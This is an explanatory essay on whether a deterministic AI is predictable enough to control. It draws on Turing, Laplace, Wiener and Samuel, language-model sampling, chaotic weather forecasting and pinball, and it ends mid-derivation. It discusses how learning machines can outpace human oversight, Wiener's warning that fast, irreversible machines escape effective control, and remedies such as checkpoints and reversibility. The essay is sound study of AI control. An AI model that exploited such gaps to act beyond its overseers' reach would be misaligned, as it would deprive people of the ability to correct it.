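# Determinism, predictability and controllability: would a purely mechanistic AI be predictable enough to control?

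## The argument that a mechanistic AI can be controlled

Determinism, predictability and controllability are different properties of a physical system, but people debating artificial intelligence often combine them into a single argument about safety. They argue that an AI is a machine, made only of circuits that obey the laws of physics, and that anyone who understands a machine can predict what it will do next and, if they dislike the prediction, make it do something else.

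Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. An AI is wholly physical.
2. Its behaviour is determined.
3. What is determined is predictable.
4. What is predictable is controllable.

The argument is seldom laid out step by step. Usually people start from the claim that AI is only mathematics or only code and go straight to the conclusion that humans will stay in charge. The best-known reply is that some deterministic systems are chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is worthless. This reply addresses only the step from "determined" to "predictable", and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave a reason to think that digital computers avoid the problem altogether. The terms therefore need definitions, and each step then needs separate treatment.

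### Four terms and a wheel

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists, minds included, is physical. It is a claim about what there is.

Determinism is a property of a system: its complete state at one time, together with its laws and its inputs, allows only one future. For a machine that moves in steps this takes one line. Write x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the input; the machine is deterministic if

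x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where f is an ordinary function, so that the same state and the same input always have the same successor. Nobody has to know x or f for this to hold.

Predictability is how well a given predictor, with a given amount of information and time, can answer a given question about the system's future to within an error they can tolerate. For example, most cooks can predict whether a kettle on a lit stove will boil within ten minutes, but no physicist can predict where the first bubble will form. Whether the kettle is predictable therefore depends on which of these someone wants to know.

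A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it into a chosen set of states and keep it there. This depends on which inputs exist and who can use them, and a complete theory of the system does not provide those inputs.

Turing described a toy machine on which one can check all this by hand. A wheel with three positions clicks round by a third of a turn every second. A lever on the outside can stop it. A lamp lights in one of the three positions. Call the positions 1, 2 and 3, with the lamp at 3:

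| Position now | Next, lever free | Next, lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

The wheel is deterministic because each combination of position and lever setting leads to exactly one next position. Anyone who knows the present position and what the lever will do can predict where the wheel will be. If it starts at position 1 and the lever stays free, it will be at position 1 again in exactly an hour, because 3,600 clicks are a whole number of turns. The wheel is also controllable, since an operator can keep the lamp on by waiting at most two seconds for it to light and then pulling the lever.

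A few changes to Turing's machine, which are not his own, show that determinism, predictability and controllability are separate properties. Without the lever, the wheel's position can still be forecast perfectly, but nobody can change it, as with a solar eclipse. If the lever is restored and the lamp is hidden from a visitor who has just walked in, the wheel is as deterministic as before, but the visitor's best guess at its position is right one time in three. A colleague who saw the lamp light a minute ago has the information the visitor lacks, and can give the same wheel's position for any second of the coming week.

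The last alteration is inside the machine, where a radioactive source now determines each second, with even odds, whether the wheel clicks or stays put. Nobody can then predict when the lamp will light. Yet a person who watches the lamp and pulls the lever when it comes on still gets the wheel into position 3 and holds it there. Starting from position 1, the wait averages four seconds, and the chance that it exceeds twenty is about 1 in 50,000. This is feedback control, which means steering by repeatedly measuring the state and correcting it, and it works here even though the machine is neither deterministic nor predictable from second to second.

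### Physical, but not necessarily determined

The radioactive source is also the standard example of why physicalism does not entail determinism. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theory gives the probability that an atom will decay in the next minute, and no further fact about the atom determines when it will decay, even though the atom is wholly physical. Other interpretations are deterministic. The one that de Broglie and Bohm developed adds hidden particle positions, and in the many-worlds interpretation every outcome occurs. Physicists have not agreed on which interpretation is right. Physicalism is compatible with all of them, so an argument from "wholly physical" to "determined" needs an extra premise.

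In *Against Free Will in the Contemporary Natural Sciences*, López-Corredoira (2004), an astrophysicist and strict materialist, argues against those who hope to find room for free will in that gap. The lack of a sufficient cause for an event does not mean that a self caused it. Chance in the laws of nature would make people less determined without making them any more the source of their actions. Similarly, attaching a Geiger counter to a computer gives it a source of randomness, but that randomness is not evidence of a will.

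The missing premise is nearly true of ordinary computers. Engineers design circuits so that small physical fluctuations do not turn a zero into a one. When chance does affect a computer's behaviour, people have generally put it there on purpose. Turing described a "digital computer with a random element", which has an instruction that in effect throws a die and stores the result, and he thought it probably wise to include such an element in a machine that learns. He gave the example of searching for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or try numbers at random.

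The sum has only one answer, 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try. Random guessing, with no record of earlier guesses, takes about 150 tries on average, and no one can predict which try will succeed, but it reaches the same answer. Adding chance to a machine therefore does not by itself defeat control. The effect on control depends on whether the random part can carry the system outside the set of states the controller cares about, and whether the controller can detect this and correct it.

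Turing also observed that nobody can normally tell from outside whether a machine has a random element, since a machine whose choices depend on the digits of pi looks just the same. Erratic behaviour therefore doesn't show whether a machine is deterministic, and a machine known to be deterministic may still behave erratically.

### From Laplace's intellect to Turing's computer

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of determinism in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). He imagines an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one moment, and that could analyse all this data. It could describe the motion of everything from the largest bodies to the smallest atom in a single formula. For such an intellect, "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Later writers called it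 Laplace's demon.

Laplace's demon expresses the idea that the world is deterministic. To predict the future, the demon must know every force and every position and be able to calculate without limit. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely removed from such an intellect, so he was not promising that science would predict everything, though people quote him as if he were. His essay also gives the demon no power to act on what it calculates.

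López-Corredoira, starting from Laplace's sentence, distinguishes two kinds of reductionism. Ontological reductionism is the thesis that a whole is the sum of its parts and their interaction, however it is divided. Epistemological reductionism is the thesis that the other sciences are special cases of the laws that physicists formulate. He says one can hold that everything is a question of physics without holding that it is a problem for physicists to deal with. The four-step argument begins with a thesis about what an AI consists of and ends with one about what people can know and do, so at some step it must assume that people have the knowledge and calculating power Laplace gave his imagined intellect.

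Turing gave the best version of this argument, which is that predicting a computer requires far less precise knowledge than predicting the universe as a whole. In the universe, he wrote, quite small errors in the state from which a prediction starts can have an overwhelming effect later. Moving an electron by a billionth of a centimetre could decide whether a man dies in an avalanche a year later or escapes it. Turing held that this does not happen in digital computers, because they are discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He claimed that reasonably accurate knowledge of such a machine's state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of its state any number of steps later, and that this is true of actual machines as well as idealised ones.

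Digital circuits can correct small errors because there are gaps between their states. If a circuit treats anything near 5 volts as a one and anything near 0 as a zero, a line that has sagged from 5 volts to 4.7 still reads as a one, and the next circuit removes the error by putting out a fresh 5 volts. Nothing in the atmosphere corrects small errors this way. Turing conceded that, strictly speaking, no discrete-state machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. Treating a light switch as definitely on or definitely off is a convenient fiction, but it is accurate enough for the computer industry to rely on it.

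He then argued that anyone with the table of a discrete-state machine can predict what it will do, and that a second computer can do the calculation if it has enough storage and runs fast enough. Such a computer can be built, and it would do for one machine what Laplace's demon was imagined to do for the universe.

The gaps between states absorb errors smaller than a gap, but they don't correct a wrong digit. If somebody has one digit of the store or one character of the input wrong, the later states may not resemble the calculated ones. The table is also too big to write out for any machine worth worrying about. The wheel has three states, while Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000, or roughly 10^50,000. The only practical way to look up a particular case in such a table is to run the program, or a copy of it, on that case.

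### The Manchester program

In the same paper, however, Turing described a program whose replies he thought no one could predict by observing it. He was answering the argument that men cannot be machines because no one has found complete laws for their behaviour. If watching could always reveal such laws where they exist, he reasoned, then watching a discrete-state machine should reveal enough to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". He doubted this. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried.

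The arithmetic is on his side, at least against brute patience. There are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, if one counts those that begin with zeros. At two seconds each, collecting every reply would take more than 600 million years. A thousand years of steady questioning yields about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million possible inputs. The observer would need to spot the rule. Turing offered a challenge here and no proof, and a clever opponent might have cracked his program by some route that he had not thought of. (Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and apparently hopeless to reverse or guess, and mathematicians have still not proved that any of them is as hard as it looks.)

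Someone who has the program can predict the device's reply to a number by typing that number into a copy and waiting two seconds. The same deterministic device is therefore perfectly predictable to its programmer but opaque to the person at the keyboard. A company that has trained an AI model is in the programmer's position, because it has all the numbers that make up the model and can run copies of it. This is a real advantage, and it counts in favour of the four-step argument. But running a copy shows only how it replies to inputs that somebody has thought to try, and only after it has run. A copy of the device can show in two seconds how it replies to a given number, but having the program is not enough to find out as quickly whether any number produces a reply with nine sevens in a row.

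Turing identified the mistake that leads people to assume a determined machine must be predictable. He said that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He argued that people who think a machine can never surprise anyone are assuming that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. He considered this assumption false, though useful in many circumstances.

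### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

In that passage, Turing was arguing against a remark by Ada Lovelace. In the 1840s, she wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he planned but never completed, could originate nothing and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Ten years after Turing's paper, the same issue came up in the journal *Science*, this time in relation to control.

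In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked a view he attributed to the man in the street. On this view, nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, so a machine must always remain open to human interference. Wiener conceded that people may well be able, in principle, to eventually understand the behaviour of any machine they can build. But he argued that nothing guarantees the understanding will take less time than the machine takes to act, or that it will come within any given number of years. Criticism of the machine may then come too late to be useful, as when a driver sees a wall but the car hits it before he can brake.

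Wiener had a working example in an IBM program that played checkers (draughts). It adjusted the weights it gave to features of the board by checking which weightings had gone with wins in its past games. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape "completely effective control". That phrase seems strong for this program, since its owner could still switch it off, but the owner could no longer explain why it made a given move or predict its next one. Whether that matters depends on what the program is connected to, and Wiener was worried about machines connected to bottle factories and missiles.

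The more lasting part of the article is about what a controller needs. Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, and that being able to change the machine's course is not enough if people lack the information on which to base their action. He compared a paralysed patient with one who has locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up either, because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Covering the lamp on the altered wheel with the radioactive source would be the equivalent of ataxia, because the lever would still work but the person holding it would not know when to pull it.

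Prediction can replace the lamp only while the computing stays ahead of the machine. With the original clockwork wheel, a person who knows the starting position can count the seconds and pull the lever without seeing the wheel. The four-step argument is about this kind of control, in which people know the mechanism, compute what it will do and act in time. Wiener warned that if a machine is so fast and irrevocable that nobody can interfere once it has started, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really desire. In his example, a factory set to maximise productivity makes unsalable bottles until its owner is bankrupt. The condition in his warning also suggests remedies, such as slowing the machine down, stopping it at checkpoints or keeping its actions reversible. Because the argument depends on relative speed, it does not apply to a machine that waits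 for approval at every step.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, on Today in Science History, reproduces the core of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. He wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

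Samuel was right that the machine's behaviour comes from its instructions. Every weight in his checkers program followed from rules he had written and games it had played. But he did not know what the weights would be. If he had, he could have typed them in. By calling what the machine derives from its instructions "subsidiary", Samuel passes over the difficulty, which is that nobody has worked out those results yet. His claim is compatible with everything Wiener said about finding out too late, because Samuel was explaining where the behaviour comes from and Wiener was asking whether people can foresee it in time.

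The reply also depends on a contrast between machines, which merely carry out instructions, and people, who have wills. A physicalist cannot easily draw that contrast. López-Corredoira accepts what Samuel offered as an absurdity. He thinks people's wants are effects of the laws of nature, and that people are puppets in nature's hands. Other physicalists keep a notion of will, but they too think people are wholly physical, and no one infers from this that other people are easy to predict or control. If being wholly physical made something controllable, people would be controllable too.

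Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier, more cheerful paper of Wiener's. He found that the fears of 1960 had turned out "largely unjustified" and spoke of an almost paranoid obsession. He also faulted the earlier paper for badly underrating what computers would do, but added that Wiener could not have foreseen it. His verdict on the fears rests on the safety record of the computers of the time, which was good. That record is evidence about new machines only as far as they resemble the old ones, and the computers of 1981 mostly ran rules that people had written.

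### The modern versions

The mechanistic view is still popular, including among people with a good deal of money at stake. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is mathematics and code, which people build, own, use and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The essay includes human control in its description of AI, whereas the four-step argument would try to derive it. Toasters are easy to control because they have very few states, a lever, and a cord that can be unplugged. Their not being alive has little to do with it, since smallpox is barely alive and took a worldwide campaign to control.

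An AI with free will could still be predictable. Some critics of the mechanistic view mistakenly assume otherwise. They grant that a mere mechanism would be controllable, but argue that an advanced AI is more than a mechanism, or has something like free will, and so must be unpredictable. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) counts a system as having free will if it meets three conditions: it acts on goals and beliefs, it has alternatives to choose from, and its own goals and beliefs make the difference to what it does. None of these requires unpredictability. People are often predictable precisely because they act for reasons that others can understand. List, for example, dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink every time he goes to a restaurant. His friends can always predict the order, but he still chooses it.

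Many philosophers set stricter conditions for free will than he does, but readers who agree with them can still use his separation of whether an AI has free will from whether anyone can predict its behavior. Answering one question settles little about the other.

List also points out that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. Suppose someone observing the wheel records only whether the lamp is on. When the lamp is off, it sometimes stays off at the next step (from position 1) and sometimes turns on (from position 2), so the lamp's present state allows two futures, although the clockwork underneath allows only one. He uses this to argue that an AI can face real alternatives at the level of its choices while its logic gates run deterministically. For control, this means that a developer who describes a model as "helpful" or "inclined to cut corners" cannot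 assume that the determinism of its circuits carries over to forecasts made in those terms.

The other point is that knowing a system's mechanism may not show how to control it. List borrows the idea of a control variable, a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in the outcome of interest. For human actions, the useful control variables are usually psychological. Giving someone a reason works better than trying to adjust their neurons, whose detailed states are too fine-grained to use for control. If AI systems are similar, then complete knowledge of the mechanism, which matters most in the four-step argument, might be knowledge at the wrong level for controlling them. How similar they are is an empirical question.

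### How a language model computes

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are language models or are built around one. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. It processes them through long chains of multiplication and addition using its weights, which are billions of numbers, or a trillion or more in the largest models. The weights start out random. A training program adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in its training text, and later rounds of training adjust them again to favour answers that score well. The model is therefore a learned system, a program whose behaviour is fixed mainly by numbers found in training rather than by rules that people wrote. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be very largely ignorant of what was going on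 inside it, though still able to some extent to predict its behaviour.

To produce text, the model takes all the tokens so far and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the only possible continuations are "mat" with a score of 2, "floor" with 1 and "roof" with 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, so a lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero. Otherwise, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats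 the computation for the next one, so a single different draw changes the input to every later step.

A pseudo-random generator, which is an ordinary deterministic program, supplies a number between 0 and 1 that determines the token. In the example at T = 1, anything up to 0.67 gives "mat" and 0.72 gives "floor". The generator starts from a number called the seed, and fixing the seed fixes every "random" choice in the run. Like Turing's machine that uses the digits of pi, the system looks random from outside, but its choices are fully determined.

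In principle, a language model is a discrete-state machine, so the argument that it can be controlled starts strong. The developer has the weights, the prompt and the seed, and small physical errors do not accumulate. In some respects, this is a better basis for prediction than a meteorologist will ever have.

Eight cases test how far this position holds. Weather forecasting tests the step from determined to predictable when the laws are well known but the starting state is not. Pinball tests whether control needs a long forecast. Sending one prompt through a language model many times tests whether a real installation is determined in the practical sense that the same input gives the same output, and repeating a training run tests this for the process that produces the weights. A theorem about containing AI systems returns to the step from determined to predictable, for someone who knows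 the program exactly. A device that receives the forecast and does the opposite tests that step again when the prediction becomes one of the inputs. A chess program stronger than the person forecasting it tests whether a reliable prediction gives that person any control. The 2026 release decision over OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra involves all four steps at once, for a model whose developer had all the weights.

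## Weather forecasting: how small errors limit prediction

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a closer look at part of a run of his computer weather model, so he restarted it with numbers from an earlier printout. The computer had stored 0.506127 but printed 0.506, so the new run started from a slightly different value. The printouts agreed at first, but the difference between them then doubled about every four simulated days, and after roughly two months of simulated weather the two runs looked nothing alike.

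The model contained no chance, and the rules were the same in both runs. Rounding made the whole difference. Two years later Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reproduced the effect in a far smaller model, of a fluid warmed from below, with only three variables:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = 28X − Y − XZ
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is how strongly the fluid is turning over, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking parts, and Z is how far the temperature departs from changing evenly with height. The computed solution circles one state of steady convection, crosses over and circles another, then crosses back. The number of circuits it makes before each crossing looks haphazard.

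Lorenz also argued that a system whose motion stays within bounds but never settles into repetition must be unstable, so states that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart. Such a system must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If it were stable, it would then stay close to the path it took the first time and go on roughly repeating its past. Applied to the atmosphere, this argument implies that prediction of the sufficiently distant future is "impossible by any method, unless the present ...". Lorenz acknowledged that no one can be certain the atmosphere never repeats, because no one has observed it forever. His results also did not establish whether "sufficiently distant" meant a few days or a few centuries.

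### How the horizon depends on the error

This behaviour was later named chaos, which is bounded deterministic motion in which small differences between starting states grow exponentially on average. Because the motion is bounded, the gap soon becomes as wide as the system's whole range, and the forecast is then no better than a state picked at random. Exponential growth alone does not have this effect. Two savings accounts at the same interest rate also drift apart exponentially, but a 1% error in the opening balance is still a 1% error decades later.

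The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If they start a small distance δ apart, then for as long as the gap stays small, their distance after time t is about

d(t) = δ exp(λt)

A forecast stops being useful when this distance reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δ exp(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

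T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Lorenz's restarted run allows a rough check of the formula. A doubling time of four days means λ = ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 per day. With δ = 0.000127 and Δ = 1, the formula gives 52 days, which fits Lorenz's recollection that the runs lost all resemblance sometime in the second month.

Prediction time depends on the logarithm of the initial error, so making that error ten times smaller always adds the same amount of time, 2.3/λ, however good the measurement already was. The exponent λ matters much more, because prediction time is inversely proportional to it. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but an error in them takes around five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can publish eclipse tables for centuries ahead. Without knowing λ, we can therefore say very little about how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted.

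The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the logistic map, a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Here are two runs from starting values that differ by a thousandth:

| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |
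| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 |

At each step, the rule multiplies a small error by the size of the rule's slope, 4 − 8x, which is close to 4 near the ends of the range and close to 0 in the middle. Over a long run, the logarithm of that factor averages ln 2, so the error doubles once per step on average. An error of 10^-10 therefore reaches order one after about 33 steps, since 2^33 is nearly 10^10. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely, to 10^-13, extends this to about 43 steps. A forecast of step 1,000 would need the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

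This map has an exact solution. The value at step n is the square of sin(2^n θ), where θ is the angle whose sine is the square root of the starting value, so one can calculate the millionth value without calculating the ones before it. But the factor 2^n also multiplies any error in θ, so even with the exact formula, someone who knows θ to ten digits can no longer predict the value after about 33 steps.

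Lorenz had found a very similar map in his convection model. He plotted each peak of Z against the next peak and idealised the curve as a rule that doubles a number if it is below one half and otherwise doubles its distance from one. Small errors exactly double at every step under this rule, and a change of variable turns the rule into the logistic map.

Turing thought digital machines escaped this kind of error growth. Lorenz's machine was digital, and it behaved as Turing expected, since the suspect vacuum tube was fine and no electrical error had built up. A logistic-map program run twice from 0.3 on the same machine will produce the same digits both times. Lorenz also pointed out that a computer with a fixed number of bits for each number has only finitely many states, so a bounded calculation must eventually repeat itself exactly, though he added that this hardly matters when the possible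 states far outnumber the steps anybody will run. But 0.300 and 0.301 still separate on that machine just as they do in the table, because digital circuits do not correct a wrong digit in the starting value.

### A horizon that better data cannot lengthen

In the formula, T has no upper limit, so better measurements always extend the forecast, although even a small extension takes a very large improvement. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in certain deterministic fluid systems, two states that differ by a small error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that shrinking the error cannot lengthen that time. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) quotes his claim that such systems are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, points out that Lorenz's 1972 talk about a butterfly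 in Brazil and a tornado in Texas was about this result. Popular accounts usually link the butterfly to the three-variable model of 1963, whose prediction horizon does grow without limit as the error shrinks.

The difference comes from the range of sizes in the atmosphere. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies, which contain smaller eddies, and errors grow faster in the small features than in the large ones. Palmer works through what this does to a forecast. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models when he wrote, and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose the observations are perfect and the model can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes pushes the remaining error down to smaller features. If errors there grow twice as fast, the improvement buys three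 and a half more days, the next halving buys half of that, and so on:

7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely many halvings would only double the original range. In the horizon formula, λ is no longer constant but rises as δ shrinks.

The equations are still deterministic. If the initial error were exactly zero, the forecast could in principle run indefinitely, but shrinking the error toward zero does not extend the forecast without limit. Palmer illustrates this with the physicist Michael Berry's example of finding part of a maggot in a bitten apple. The smaller the piece you find, the more of the maggot you have eaten, but if you find none, you may have eaten none.

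The seven days and the factor of two are Palmer's illustration, and he wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have this property. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual estimate of two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days and extrapolated from there. Later simulations, which include processes that Lorenz's 1969 model left out, put the limit at about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

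### Machine-learning models and the two-week limit

Since about 2022, weather models based on neural networks have come into use. Developers train the network on about forty years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a few hours later, usually 6 to 24, and the software feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. These models now rival or beat physics-based ones on many standard scores, and they need far less computation to run.

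Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, they looked for changes to the starting state that would have made the forecast accurate. They already knew the actual weather, so they could run the forecast, measure its error, trace that error back through the network to the starting values, adjust those values slightly and repeat, hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such data. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a subset of 61 cases, with higher numerical precision and a longer fitting window, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. By convention, a forecast is useful if its departures from the normal weather for the season correlate with the real departures at 0.6 or better.

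These are forecasts of past weather, made from starting states that were adjusted using the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist, and say they have no way of finding them in real time. It is also doubtful that the adjusted states describe the real atmosphere more accurately. When Vonich and Hakim put them into Huawei's Pangu-Weather, a different network, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of that gap comes from differences in what the two networks accept as input, but part of the adjustment was evidently compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Another reason for caution is that GraphCast is itself chaotic. Its errors double in about a day, so an optimiser that uses the known outcome can greatly change the later forecast by making small changes to the starting state.

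The other doubt is whether these networks contain the process that is supposed to limit prediction. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that tiny differences grew only slowly in Pangu-Weather. In 2026 Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the test on six machine-learning models and a conventional physics-based one. They started small sets of forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of today's normal uncertainty. In the finest version of the physics-based model, which resolves individual storm clouds, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger network, showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast and some others showed faster early growth,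 but it was unrelated to rain and came from numerical noise. In two models it disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics processors to ordinary ones.

Selz and Craig then varied the initial error over ten sizes and measured how long the forecasts took to diverge by a set amount. They call this amount arbitrary because it depends on what a particular user will tolerate, like Δ in the horizon formula. As the initial error shrank, the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days in the physics-based model. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora it kept growing, as it would if the atmosphere had no predictability limit.

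Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the networks lack the early burst of error growth because their training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors multiply. They think this omission also partly explains why the networks forecast large weather patterns well. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When the team ran each of them continuously, the 24-hour network was useful for 9.3 days and showed no burst. The 1-hour network showed something resembling the burst and was useful for only 2.0 days, but it also takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. The team found cleaner evidence in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at coarse time steps, had a Lyapunov exponent about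 eight times smaller than the true one. A network given everything came close to the true value, but its forecasts of the slow variables were much worse.

Some newer networks produce many forecasts at once and learn from data how far apart these should be, which might have solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 forecasts from each of four such models with 50 from the European weather centre's physics-based model. In all four, differences between forecasts spread realistically to larger scales. At wavelengths around 400 km, three of them began with about as much spread as they would ever have, so only the fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, could have shown rapid growth, and it did not. All the forecasts started from a single date in June 2021.

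So the networks have not overturned the two-week estimate. A model without fast-growing small errors cannot show that the atmosphere lacks them, and this considerably weakens the case for a month of predictability. Vonich and Hakim reply that the small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, in which case leaving them out would make little difference to the networks' forecasts. Nobody can run the real atmosphere twice to settle this. Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models on this question, but those are simulations too, and their results differ by several days. The dispute matters little to working forecasters for now because, by one estimate that Selz and Craig cite, the butterfly effect becomes the main obstacle only once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, better data will continue to make longer forecasts possible.

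### Forecasting the odds

Weather services usually deal with error growth by running an ensemble of forecasts, typically 50, from almost identical starting conditions, Palmer explains. If it rains on Thursday in 35 of them, the chance of rain is about 70%. The spread also shows how predictable the weather is that week, since the forecasts stay close together from some starting conditions and scatter quickly from others. People can check the probabilities by counting how often it rains after a forecast of a 70% chance, which should be about seven times in ten. Palmer reports that aid agencies, which used to wait for a disaster, now send in food and medicine when the forecast probability passes a threshold they set in advance.

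Most weather models now also use randomness to represent clouds and eddies that are too small to compute, so the best available forecast of a system with deterministic equations comes from a program that is partly random.

Far enough ahead, the members of an ensemble spread across the system's full range of behaviour, and the starting state no longer helps to predict the later one. Forecasters can then use only the long-run distribution, which can be very regular. In the logistic map, for nearly every starting value, the number is below 0.1 on about 20% of steps. Somebody who knows the starting value to ten digits still cannot predict whether step 1,000 will be below 0.1, but can say that the chance is about 20%. Climate is the corresponding distribution for weather. A forecaster in January cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July, but can be confident that July will be warmer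 than January.

Such statistics hold only while the rules and outside conditions stay the same. Changing the 4 in the logistic map to 3.8 changes the frequencies, and adding carbon dioxide to the air changes the climate. To predict that change, climate scientists need to know the concentration of the gas far more than today's winds. A distribution is enough for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who needs the odds of a great storm over fifty years, but not for a captain leaving port, who needs to know tomorrow's weather.

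### What the appeal to initial conditions refutes

As a reply to the four-step argument, the butterfly effect refutes the general claim that whatever is determined can be predicted, if this means that people who know a system's laws can forecast its details as far ahead as they like. The logistic map is a sufficient counterexample. Its law fits on one line and involves no chance, yet knowing the starting value to ten digits no longer helps to predict the map's value after about 33 steps.

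The limit that small errors place on prediction does not make the system any less determined. It also does not rule out short-range or probabilistic forecasts, which may be all that someone needs.

The argument from initial conditions also depends on two facts about the system. Small differences must grow quickly in it, and chaos in the atmosphere is no evidence that they do so in any particular computer program. The initial error, δ, must also be greater than zero. It always is for a meteorologist, but it is zero for someone running an exact copy of a program on the same input, however chaotic the calculation. The argument therefore applies to Turing's discrete-state machines only when something is missing from the copy, such as what a user will type next or what a sensor will detect.

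The horizon formula does not establish how predictability relates to controllability. It gives how far ahead someone can forecast from a single observation of the system. Weather services take new observations every few hours and start a new forecast each time, which reduces the error before it has grown very far. Feedback control also relies on repeated observations, so it may never need a forecast that reaches beyond the next one.

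## Pinball: controlling what cannot be predicted far ahead

A pinball's path follows simple geometry, but nobody can predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces. Some people are still far better at pinball than others, so the game is a good test of whether control needs a long forecast. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) used the game to argue that chaos limits the skill of any player, however intelligent.

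He reduces the table to three round disks of radius R at the corners of a triangle, with a gap of at least L between any two. The board is flat and frictionless, the ball bounces perfectly, and the aim is to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible. Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance db apart, and hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. A ball whose path misses the disk's centre by b strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, so the two angles differ by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles that difference. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart, and since cos θ is never more than 1,

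new distance ≥ (2L/R) × old distance

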